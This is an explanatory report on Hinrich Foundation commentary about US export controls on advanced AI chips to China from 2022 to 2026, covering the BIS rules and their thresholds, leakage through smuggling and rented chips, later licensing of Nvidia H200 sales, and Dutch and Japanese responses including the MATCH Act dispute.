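# Hinrich Foundation commentary on US export controls on advanced AI chips, 2022–2024

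## What did the US rules restrict, and who wrote about them for the Hinrich Foundation?

The Hinrich Foundation is a philanthropic organisation in Singapore that publishes research and commentary on international trade. Between 2022 and 2024 its fellows and outside contributors wrote about US export controls on advanced AI chips. Export controls require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed products, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted China's access to the chips that developers use to train AI systems and to the machines that make such chips. On 17 October 2023 it changed the thresholds and widened the restrictions. The foundation's commentary is a small body of work, mostly short articles, about whether the controls would hold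 China back, how other governments would react, and what companies and trade would lose.

### The foundation and how it publishes

Merle Hinrich, who launched the Hong Kong trade-media group Asian Sources in 1970, set up the Hinrich Foundation in 2012, according to the foundation's *Founded and led by a global trade entrepreneur and innovator*. The World Economic Forum's *Hinrich Foundation* profile gives Singapore as its headquarters. The foundation describes itself as an endowed not-for-profit and lists "opposing protectionism and the weaponization of trade" among its aims.

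The Hinrich Foundation publishes a mix of views, not just those of opponents of export controls. Its guide to its own publications, *Techno-nationalism and its impact on geopolitics and trade* (2023), lists a defence of American industrial policy next to an article that presents the same policy as a threat to the world trading order. The foundation's articles carry a notice that their authors are solely responsible for the facts and opinions in them.

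Research fellows write articles and long reports under the Hinrich Foundation's name. Outside contributors, usually from universities and think tanks, write others, some of which were first published elsewhere. The foundation also supports research by partner organisations, compiles unsigned reading lists of other people's work, and publishes podcasts and summaries of its events. A reading list or an event summary is weaker evidence of anyone's considered view than a signed article.

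### Why AI depends on a few countries' chips

The AI model behind a chatbot contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes these numbers step by step until the model's output improves. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Specialised processors, many of them descended from graphics chips, do thousands of these multiplications at once. One processor would still take far too long, so developers divide the job among thousands, which continually exchange partial results. Training speed therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but a developer needs more of them, more electricity and more time.

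*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the 2022 controls to demand for advanced chips and to the small number of countries that can supply them. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI processors but rely on foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. The largest foundry company is in Taiwan.

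Rob York and Akhil Ramesh of Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, mapped the supply chain for the foundation in *De-risking semiconductor supply chains* (2023). According to the version Pacific Forum reissued that November, three US-based firms hold more than 70 per cent of the market for chip-design software, while Chinese tools account for just over 2 per cent. US and British companies control about 90 per cent of the market for core intellectual property, the ready-made circuit designs that chip designers license and build on.

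Manufacturing equipment is just as concentrated. *Preserving the Chokepoints*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a market for advanced chipmaking tools that a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms dominate. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. China makes many chips, but it has depended on foreign suppliers at nearly every stage of making the most advanced ones, and the US government set out to use that dependence.

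### The October 2022 rule

Under the Trump administration, US restrictions on chip exports to China targeted particular organisations: the telecommunications company Huawei, suppliers to the Chinese military, and firms involved in human rights abuses. The October 2022 rule applied to all of China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes it as the most expansive export control action in decades.

*In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, divides the controls into two groups. List-based controls cover products with specified technical properties, and anyone exporting them to China needs a licence. End-use controls depend on where an item is going, so even an ordinary, unlisted component may need a licence if the exporter knows it will end up in a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip factory.

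BIS controlled an AI chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for calculating speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS published four days after the rule, Gregory Allen explained that the restrictions blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The US government had already told the companies this, and the news had become public on 1 September.

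The controls on chipmaking tools were meant to stop China from making the chips it could no longer buy. They covered equipment for factories making advanced memory chips or logic chips, which perform calculations, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer. The nanometre figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean denser, faster chips. BIS would by default deny licences for Chinese-owned factories making such chips and would judge foreign-owned factories in China case by case.

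Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* dates the main control on software for cutting-edge chip design to August 2022, when the United States carried out an agreement with other governments. The October package added controls on software and know-how connected with the newly listed chips and tools. Commentators, including some of the foundation's, often treat the two steps as one.

BIS also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if no American product was involved. Stephen Olson, a fellow of the foundation, summarised this as a ban on Americans working for Chinese semiconductor companies. His summary is broader than the rule, which depended on what the factory made.

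The foreign direct product rule extended US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. If a Chinese company designs a fast AI processor and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, no American firm is a party to the sale. The chip still needs a US licence before it can go to China, because the foundry uses American machines and software. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal summary in a Cambridge journal, this reach mattered because every high-end chip in the world had some connection to the United States and China had no substitutes of equal quality.

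### What changed in October 2023, and why

The two-part test for AI chips had a weakness, and Nvidia's A100 shows it in a few lines of arithmetic. The A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. BIS's measure multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's score is 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. It also exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both thresholds and needed a licence. Nvidia then brought out the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculates as fast as the A100 and has the same score, but Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. This put the chip below one of the two thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* records that Nvidia did the same with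 the H100, the A100's faster successor.

Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips work together, though engineers can reduce it by arranging the work to move less data. The handicap is small for jobs that fit on one chip or a few.

The October 2023 rule closed this route. BIS removed the link-speed test, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard explained in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, and a score of 4,800 on what BIS named total processing performance was now enough by itself to make a chip controlled. The A800 became controlled, although the chip itself had not changed.

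BIS also anticipated another workaround, in which a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, for the customer to reconnect. The rule therefore added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 came under the strictest control if its density reached 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0, so it and the A800 would have met this density threshold too. Some chips below these levels could still go to China once the exporter had notified BIS.

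Other changes concerned the buyer. Chinese companies had been able to obtain restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad, which CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* treats as a main concern of the new rule. BIS now required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buying office was. It also extended licensing to 43 more countries, including Kyrgyzstan, where trade in chips had risen suspiciously. Companion rules revised the list of chipmaking tools and placed several Chinese chip designers on the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

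All of these changes fit the purpose of curbing workarounds, as given in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023). One workaround remained, because a Chinese company could still rent time on controlled chips in someone else's data centre. Baker McKenzie (2023) noted that BIS only asked for public comments on this. Most of the new provisions took effect on 17 November 2023.

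### The commentary

The foundation began publishing on chips before either rule, with three long reports by Alex Capri, a research fellow who also teaches at the National University of Singapore. The reports were organised around techno-nationalism, which Capri (2020), in *Semiconductors at the Heart of the US-China Tech War*, defined as a new strain of mercantilism, the old doctrine that a state should manage trade to increase its own power. Techno-nationalism links technological innovation directly to a country's prosperity, social stability and national security, and governments use that link to justify intervening in markets. Capri applied the term to both Washington and Beijing.

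Export controls had a chapter of their own in that first report. In the second, *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors* (2021), Capri argued that fear of new controls had already led Chinese technology companies to stockpile advanced chips, which worsened the global shortage of the time. The third, *China's microchip ambitions* (2021), returned to four themes that run through the series:

- the strategic separation of the US and Chinese economies
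- alliances between governments over technology
- state support for favoured industries
- the future of "in-China-for-China" strategies

In the Hinrich Foundation's *CHIPS on the table* (2022), an article on new US chip subsidies, Capri wrote that foreign chipmakers had for years sold older technology to Chinese customers, which kept them clear of US controls and kept their most valuable designs away from competitors. He warned in August 2022 that Washington was already moving its licensing threshold towards older chips and putting this business at risk.

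The foundation applies the term "techno-nationalism" to the later commentary more than the writers do. In February 2023 it gathered much of its work on technology under the term, and its website links to Capri's reports from other writers' articles. The three signed articles that deal most directly with the controls do not use the term in their arguments, and they focus more on how export controls work than on naming an era.

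Douglas Fuller, a political economist at City University of Hong Kong, wrote the earliest of these commentaries, *Biden's united front targets China's fight for silicon supremacy*. The Hinrich Foundation published it on 5 July 2022, three months before the first rule. Fuller defended the administration's policy of narrow, predictable controls, which it would soon abandon. He argued that these controls served the United States well and that broad ones would push Chinese and foreign companies to build a supply chain without it.

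The Hinrich Foundation's immediate response to the October rule was a reading list, *The chip wars take a dramatic turn* (2022), published on 18 October. Its unnamed compilers called the rule a "watershed" in US-China trade and asked whether it would speed up Chinese development and cost American firms sales. Four of the eight articles they recommended on the subject predate the rule, so the list covers the wider debate more than reactions to the rule. They returned to the subject on 21 February 2023 in the foundation's *US-China trade and technology competition* (2023), where they called the controls "game-changing" and now focused on what China might do in return.

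Signed analysis came eight months after the rule, when the Hinrich Foundation published Olson's *Will US semiconductor restrictions on China backfire?* (2023) on 13 June. Olson, a former US trade negotiator who was a senior research fellow until January 2024, reserved judgement. He thought the outcome would depend on the damage to American industry, the force of any Chinese retaliation and the amount of leakage.

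William Reinsch and Emily Benson, both of CSIS, were more willing to make predictions. Reinsch had been the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration. The Hinrich Foundation published their *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023) on 11 July, but East Asia Forum had first run the text on 15 June as *US chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023). They argued that the United States had stopped raising its threshold as technology advanced and had fixed it instead, so the controls would cover more products and cost more every year.

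In their supply-chain paper of 26 September 2023, York and Ramesh argued that the United States and its partners were ahead in semiconductors and that their lead depended on American manufacturing and on whether China achieved breakthroughs in chip design. York (2023) thanked the foundation for supporting the research. On 6 October, the foundation and the Singapore Institute of International Affairs held a roundtable, with opening remarks by James Green of Google and Paul Triolo of CSIS. In a summary published on 31 October, the Hinrich Foundation (2023) reported a concern that policymakers did not fully grasp how intricate chip supply chains are. The summary does not attribute its points to particular speakers.

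The roundtable took place eleven days before the October 2023 rule, and its summary came out two weeks after the rule but does not mention it. In the Hinrich Foundation's podcast of 14 November, *The semiconductor trade wars* (2023), York and Ramesh discussed supply chains and trade restrictions in general with Robb Gordon, a policy director at the chipmaker Intel. Searches by topic, and under the names of Capri, Keith Rockwell and Chuin Wei Yap, who have also written for the foundation, found no Hinrich article on the October 2023 rule. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist. The signed articles found are all from an earlier stage. Fuller wrote before there was a country-wide rule, and Olson, Reinsch and Benson wrote while Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 to China.

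## Did the authors think the controls would work?

In his June 2023 article for the Hinrich Foundation, Olson thought a firm verdict on the October 2022 rule was years away and that the contest could last decades. His three tests of the rule were harm to American industry, Chinese retaliation and leakage. Leakage bears most directly on whether the controls would keep advanced chips out of China.

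Olson assumed that controls this broad would leak. He cared about whether Washington could keep the leakage low enough to achieve its aim, and he saw early signs of trouble. Some Chinese AI companies seemed to be renting restricted chips through cloud services, so the chips didn't have to enter China. Others seemed to be buying them through intermediaries.

Olson also pointed to military-civil fusion, China's policy of expecting private companies to help the military obtain important technologies. If that policy works as intended, a sale to a civilian company may also supply the military. He wrote that the People's Liberation Army had apparently already used intermediaries to get American chips relevant to advanced weapons.

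Olson also doubted that Washington could police rules that reach so far abroad. To enforce the foreign direct product rule, US officials depend on other governments for inspections and on sellers for honest records.

### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, write that DeepSeek reportedly trained a model released in May 2024 on A100s stockpiled before the October 2022 rule. It trained its stronger R1 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. R1 so exceeded what financial analysts expected of a Chinese company that the Nasdaq fell 3.1 per cent in a day.

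Olson's leakage test does not capture this case, because the chips were sold legally. The case is evidence that the 2022 rule was poorly drafted, since its link-speed test let through chips that BIS later described as "nearly comparable" for training AI models. It is much weaker evidence against the 2023 rule, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years. A supporter of the controls can reasonably answer that the effect comes late, as the older chips wear out and become outdated.

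Smuggling is closer to what Olson had in mind. In *Where the Chips Fall*, CSIS researchers Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher cite investigative reports of smuggling, including bulk orders worth more than $100 million. The goods included whole servers as well as loose chips, which suggests that the buyers were equipping data centres. In response, BIS published eight new warning signs for exporters in December 2024 and expected them to show that they had checked where their goods would end up.

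The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, involves both an intermediary and a cloud service. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean officers the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry. In November 2026 the two departments still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Whatever the inquiry finds, its slow pace supports Olson's doubts about enforcing the rules abroad.

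Renting access to the chips was even easier, and the October 2023 rule had left this open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, almost three and a half years after Olson's article. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

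As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance. That equals about 2,400 A100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,404

Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing capacity, but BIS counts linked data centres together so that operators cannot split a large contract among several sites. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempted many American-owned buyers.

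It is hard to establish how much training Chinese companies have done on rented or smuggled chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quotes a lawyer who thinks this may have happened outside China. The article does not describe the signs, so it is weak evidence for a claim about every leading model.

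### The moving threshold and the fixed line

Reinsch and Benson, in their July 2023 article for the Hinrich Foundation, put less weight on leaks than on where Washington had set the threshold for controls. For nearly 30 years the United States had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in technology. When a new generation appeared, officials raised the threshold and allowed exports of an older one. American companies sold China the older products and spent the proceeds on research. Chinese customers who could buy a good American product also had less reason to pay for the development of a Chinese one.

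The October 2022 rule set a fixed threshold, which the Biden administration did not intend to raise. The scores of three Nvidia chips on BIS's measure show how quickly the technology exceeded that threshold.

| Nvidia chip | A leading chip of | Calculation | Score | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2025 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

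BIS set the threshold at 4,800, just below the score of the two-year-old A100. By 2025 a leading chip scored seven and a half times the threshold. The A100 was by then two generations behind and would have been due for release to China under the old policy, but the fixed threshold still restricts it and every faster data-centre chip released since.

Reinsch and Benson concluded that enforcement would get harder. BIS would have to watch more products and sellers, and as the restricted chips became common, more buyers would want them for ordinary uses.

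Their reasoning about the fixed line is sound, but new rules also added to the list. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them running, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List. To show what enforcement had come to involve, Harithas and Schumacher describe an advanced factory and a legacy factory at SMIC, China's leading foundry. An overhead track carried silicon wafers between them, so they worked as one plant, though on paper a supplier could sell a machine to the legacy factory. BIS had to tell exporters to check whether their customers' buildings were connected.

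### Which Nvidia chips can China buy now?

The fixed limit lasted about three years. Nvidia designed another chip for Chinese customers, the H20, to comply with the October 2023 rule. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip that the Biden-era rules had kept from China.

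The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally changed its policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026. BIS had been reviewing licence applications for such chips with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It now decides case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory can move less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The B200, which scores 36,000, does not, and BIS still presumes denial for chips above the limits.

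Washington therefore now has two thresholds. The H200 still needs a licence under the old threshold of 4,800, but the threshold above which an exporter should expect a refusal has risen to 21,000. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in the bureau's announcement, saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". Reinsch and Benson had described the end of a policy based on nearly the same principle. The H200 is one generation behind the B200 and two behind Vera Rubin, for which Nvidia had a backlog of orders by November 2026.

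The new policy has conditions that a simple moving threshold would not have. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exporters must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The concession applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must first be shipped to the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

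Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, which had sought more than 3.4 million, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged military links, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

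Olson had worried that military-civil fusion would let the army get chips through civilian buyers. In this case, any chips it got that way would have been sold under licence. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The department replied that its January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

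Far fewer chips arrived than Washington approved, largely because Beijing restricted imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

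Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Two days later Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. US policy still lets Chinese companies buy the H200 and weaker chips under licence, but Nvidia has stopped supplying the H200.

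### Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Reinsch and Benson thought the October 2022 rule would "almost certainly" accelerate China's plans to develop its own technology. Olson also expected China to try harder and warned that American companies might one day face stronger Chinese competitors as a result. But he added that China had committed to building these industries before the rule, so the controls might change the pace of the effort more than its direction.

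Reinsch and Benson did not really disagree. They acknowledged that China had chosen independent development many years earlier, and that selling it older products was doing less and less to discourage this. They cited the call for "greater self-reliance" in a report to the Communist Party congress of October 2022 as a sign of Chinese intentions. The congress opened nine days after BIS issued the rule, so the report is better evidence of the existing commitment Olson described than of a reaction to the rule.

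Sales of chipmaking tools give a firmer measure. In *Tech War or Phony War?*, a follow-up to his earlier commentary for the foundation, Fuller (2023) studied how the tool controls had worked in their first year. One product group he examined was deposition equipment, which lays thin films of material on a wafer. Chinese suppliers' share of Chinese foundries' purchases of this equipment rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that growth came before the October 2022 rule. It followed earlier US sanctions on particular companies, above all Huawei, and new Chinese subsidies and tax breaks for toolmakers. The figures fit the idea that restrictions push Chinese buyers towards local suppliers, but they do not measure what the 2022 rule added.

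Most of the gains were in equipment for older processes, at 28 nanometres and above. Chinese companies had almost no commercial presence in lithography. Fuller also explained why strict controls might hold Chinese toolmakers back. KLA, an American maker of inspection and measuring machines, improves its products with data from the advanced factories that use them. Chinese competitors without access to such factories could fall further behind.

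In September 2023 Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone seemed to show that the controls had failed. SMIC had made the phone's main processor with a 7-nanometre process, well past the 14-nanometre limit that the controls on chipmaking tools were meant to enforce. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used an older kind of lithography, splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another.

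Fuller attributed this success mainly to how BIS had handled licences. A source close to American toolmakers told him that officials had widely approved sales with little regard for the technical standards in the rule. SMIC also used the names of its older factories to order equipment that could plausibly be useful only in its advanced Shanghai factory. Outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought the spare parts.

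There was also an error in the rule itself. BIS restricted lithography machines that could print details of 45 nanometres or finer, and it calculated this ability by multiplying a process factor by the wavelength of the light and dividing by a measure of the lens. For the older machines that SMIC needed, the wavelength is 193 nanometres and the lens measure is 1.35. BIS set the factor at 0.35:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50

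On this formula the machines could manage only 50 nanometres and escaped the restriction. In practice they can reach 38.

Fuller's account rests partly on an anonymous source, but SMIC's dependence on foreign machines supports it. So does the surge in Chinese orders for foreign equipment in the third quarter of 2023, which would make little sense if local tools could do the same work. The phone is therefore poor evidence that strict controls would fail, because BIS had not yet tried them. Fuller expected strict licensing and a lack of servicing for SMIC's existing machines to eventually push China's most advanced process back from 7 to 14 nanometres. He thought Chinese chipmakers might lose interest in local tools if licensing stayed loose. Reinsch and Benson had made the same point about the old policy on chips.

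Supporters of the controls also reply that the policy can succeed even if China advances. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set the goal of keeping "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Harithas and Schumacher describe the controls as a way to degrade China's AI capabilities over time rather than stop its immediate progress. If SMIC needs several printing steps where a competitor with better machines needs one, each chip takes more work to make, which is partly what the policy was meant to achieve.

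This is a fair description of the aim, but it makes failure hard to recognise. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls, so one can claim that almost any Chinese advance would otherwise have come sooner. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, set a stricter standard in December 2023, when she said America was a couple of years ahead and promised not to let China catch up. In March 2025 Allen and Goldston judged that China's AI industry remained competitive with America's despite the controls.

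According to James, Chinese-made chips were taking over the Chinese market by August 2026, partly because of their quality and partly because Beijing was keeping most H200s out. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If he is right, the old bargain no longer works as Reinsch and Benson described it. Washington has again offered China chips a generation or two behind the best, but Beijing has turned most of them away.

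Chinese companies seem to have wanted them anyway. Applicants may ask for more than they expect to receive, but requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese manufacturers were not yet making enough good AI chips to meet demand at home.

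## How did they expect allied governments and China to respond?

Fuller had seen this Chinese demand for American technology as one of Washington's main advantages. In his July 2022 article for the Hinrich Foundation, he described an informal coalition of American toolmakers, their Japanese and Dutch competitors, and the Chinese companies that bought from all of them. Washington was then cutting off only particular organisations, so most Chinese chipmakers could keep buying foreign machines and had little reason to risk using local ones.

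Fuller thought broader controls would break up this coalition. Foreign suppliers would want to protect their Chinese sales from US rules, Chinese customers would want suppliers that Washington could not cut off, and together they would build a supply chain without American technology. Fuller attributed the narrow policy to a balance between rival camps in the Biden administration rather than to a strategy, and he feared that Congress or the National Security Council would upset that balance.

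Japanese toolmakers were already telling Chinese customers that their machines carried less regulatory risk than American ones. ASML had agreed not to deliver extreme ultraviolet machines to the targeted Chinese firms, but sales of its previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light, were booming. In 2020 KLA's chief executive had suggested that the company might remove American content from its products to put them beyond US controls. American toolmakers had also run an exercise to see how quickly someone could build an advanced chip plant with no US content. The fastest route, which combined such "de-Americanized" equipment with ASML's machines, would take four to six years.

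That estimate came from companies with a strong interest in keeping the Chinese market open. It also relied on ASML, so the Dutch government could block the fastest route by restricting ASML's exports. Fuller's forecast therefore depended heavily on allied governments, and he saw little sign that they would help. South Korea and Japan had met American proposals for a joint policy with "much passive resistance".

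Olson had the same doubt a year later, writing that long-term cooperation from partner countries was perhaps the biggest open question about the October 2022 rule. Washington was asking them to give up a huge market, and they might not agree that China's technological rise was so threatening. Reinsch and Benson argued that Washington had to consider the political and economic burdens it was asking allies to bear, as well as its own. They noted that Japan had already joined the controls and that South Korea and Taiwan were under growing pressure to follow.

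### How Japan and the Netherlands joined

BIS issued the October 2022 rule without US allies, although US officials had sought their support for months. The Diplomat (2023) judged that the controls were unlikely to succeed in the long run unless the Netherlands and Japan took part.

Washington worried about backfilling, in which foreign suppliers take the sales that US firms are no longer allowed to make. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains why. American firms dominated several kinds of chipmaking tools, including those for deposition and etching. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stopped competing in these tools because developing a rival machine could cost billions of dollars and win only a small, unprofitable share of the market. That investment might become profitable once American firms had to leave the advanced part of the Chinese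 market, and the newcomers could then use their Chinese profits to challenge American firms elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

According to CSIS, Washington went first partly because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could, and partly to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

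In late January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They did not publish it, probably to lower the risk of Chinese retaliation. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to prevent backfilling, in which their companies would replace restricted American sales. Taiwan had already said publicly that it would help enforce the foreign direct product rule. Washington had also given Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year permits to keep buying American tools for their advanced factories in China, which already limited some of the costs to allies that Reinsch and Benson would raise.

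Japan's licensing rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch rules on 1 September, nearly eleven months after the American ones. *The European front of the war over microchips*, published by the Warsaw research centre OSW, notes that neither government named China as the target. The Dutch rules covered three of ASML's four deep ultraviolet systems. Chinese buyers could still get the fourth, the NXT:1980Di, and OSW expected them to use it to make 28-nanometre chips.

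Washington restricted that type of machine on its own authority later in 2023. The Dutch government then brought the 1970i and 1980i models under its own licensing on 7 September 2024. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* describes the Dutch controls as nearly identical to the American ones. This mostly changed who issued the licences. The Netherlands accepted Washington's limit and regained the right to apply it. ASML could once again send all its applications to the Dutch government, as the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips pointed out.

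Both governments joined the controls on the most advanced tools within a year, despite Olson's doubt about cooperation, and the Dutch later tightened their rules. But the controls still depend on allies' consent. In March 2025 Allen and Goldston wrote that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan held key positions in the supply chain, which limited what the United States could achieve alone.

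### Did foreign suppliers take American sales?

A critic quoted in WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* said that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the October 2022 rule would help their business in China. He warned that the January 2023 deal might be a "Pyrrhic victory" unless allies copied the whole American system, including its controls on people and its broad end-use controls. Otherwise, a Japanese engineer could do work in a Chinese factory that an American could not.

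These were expectations, and there is little firm evidence that backfilling happened. The most striking figure comes from OSW, which reports that Chinese imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment rose 64.8 per cent in the first seven months of 2023 from a year earlier. Nearly all of the equipment came from ASML. But Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99 per cent of the world's main lithography machines in 2019, so ASML had almost no American sales to take. Chinese factories were more likely stocking up before the Dutch rules began.

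Backfilling would show up in the tools that American firms dominate, for example if Japanese deposition machines had replaced American ones in Chinese factories after October 2022. The deposition figures in Fuller's 2023 study do not settle whether this happened, because they measure the gains of Chinese suppliers, not Japanese ones.

The import surge shows a drawback of acting without allies. For most of a year, Chinese chipmakers knew that Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment were likely and could still buy the equipment.

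### The dispute over the MATCH Act

In 2026 members of Congress tried to legislate allied cooperation. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would stop exports to China of all immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer. Van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, notes that existing rules restrict only some of ASML's sales of these machines.

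Under the proposed MATCH Act, allied governments would have 150 days to adopt rules comparable to those of the US. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), from China's state news agency, reports that the Commerce Department would otherwise have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk.

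The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised his objections in Washington in June. He shared American concerns about military use of the technology, and on the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains. But he said "cooperation by force" was undesirable.

By November Sjoerdsma was blunter. In Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), he said the bill goes "too far" because it also covers technology that cannot make AI chips. He promised to resist it even if Congress passed it. Dutch members of parliament made a similar complaint in a letter to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

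The Dutch went along with controls on the most advanced machines but objected when Washington moved towards older ones, which is close to what Fuller wrote in 2022. They also objected on grounds of sovereignty, which Fuller's argument does not cover. A government may want to decide for itself even when it agrees with the policy, as the Dutch licensing change of 2024 suggests.

The Dutch also changed how they dealt with the rest of Europe. In 2023 they insisted that export controls were a national matter and negotiated with Washington without EU institutions, which annoyed Belgium and some other members. In November 2026 they asked their EU partners for help. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that the European Commission and major member states supported them.

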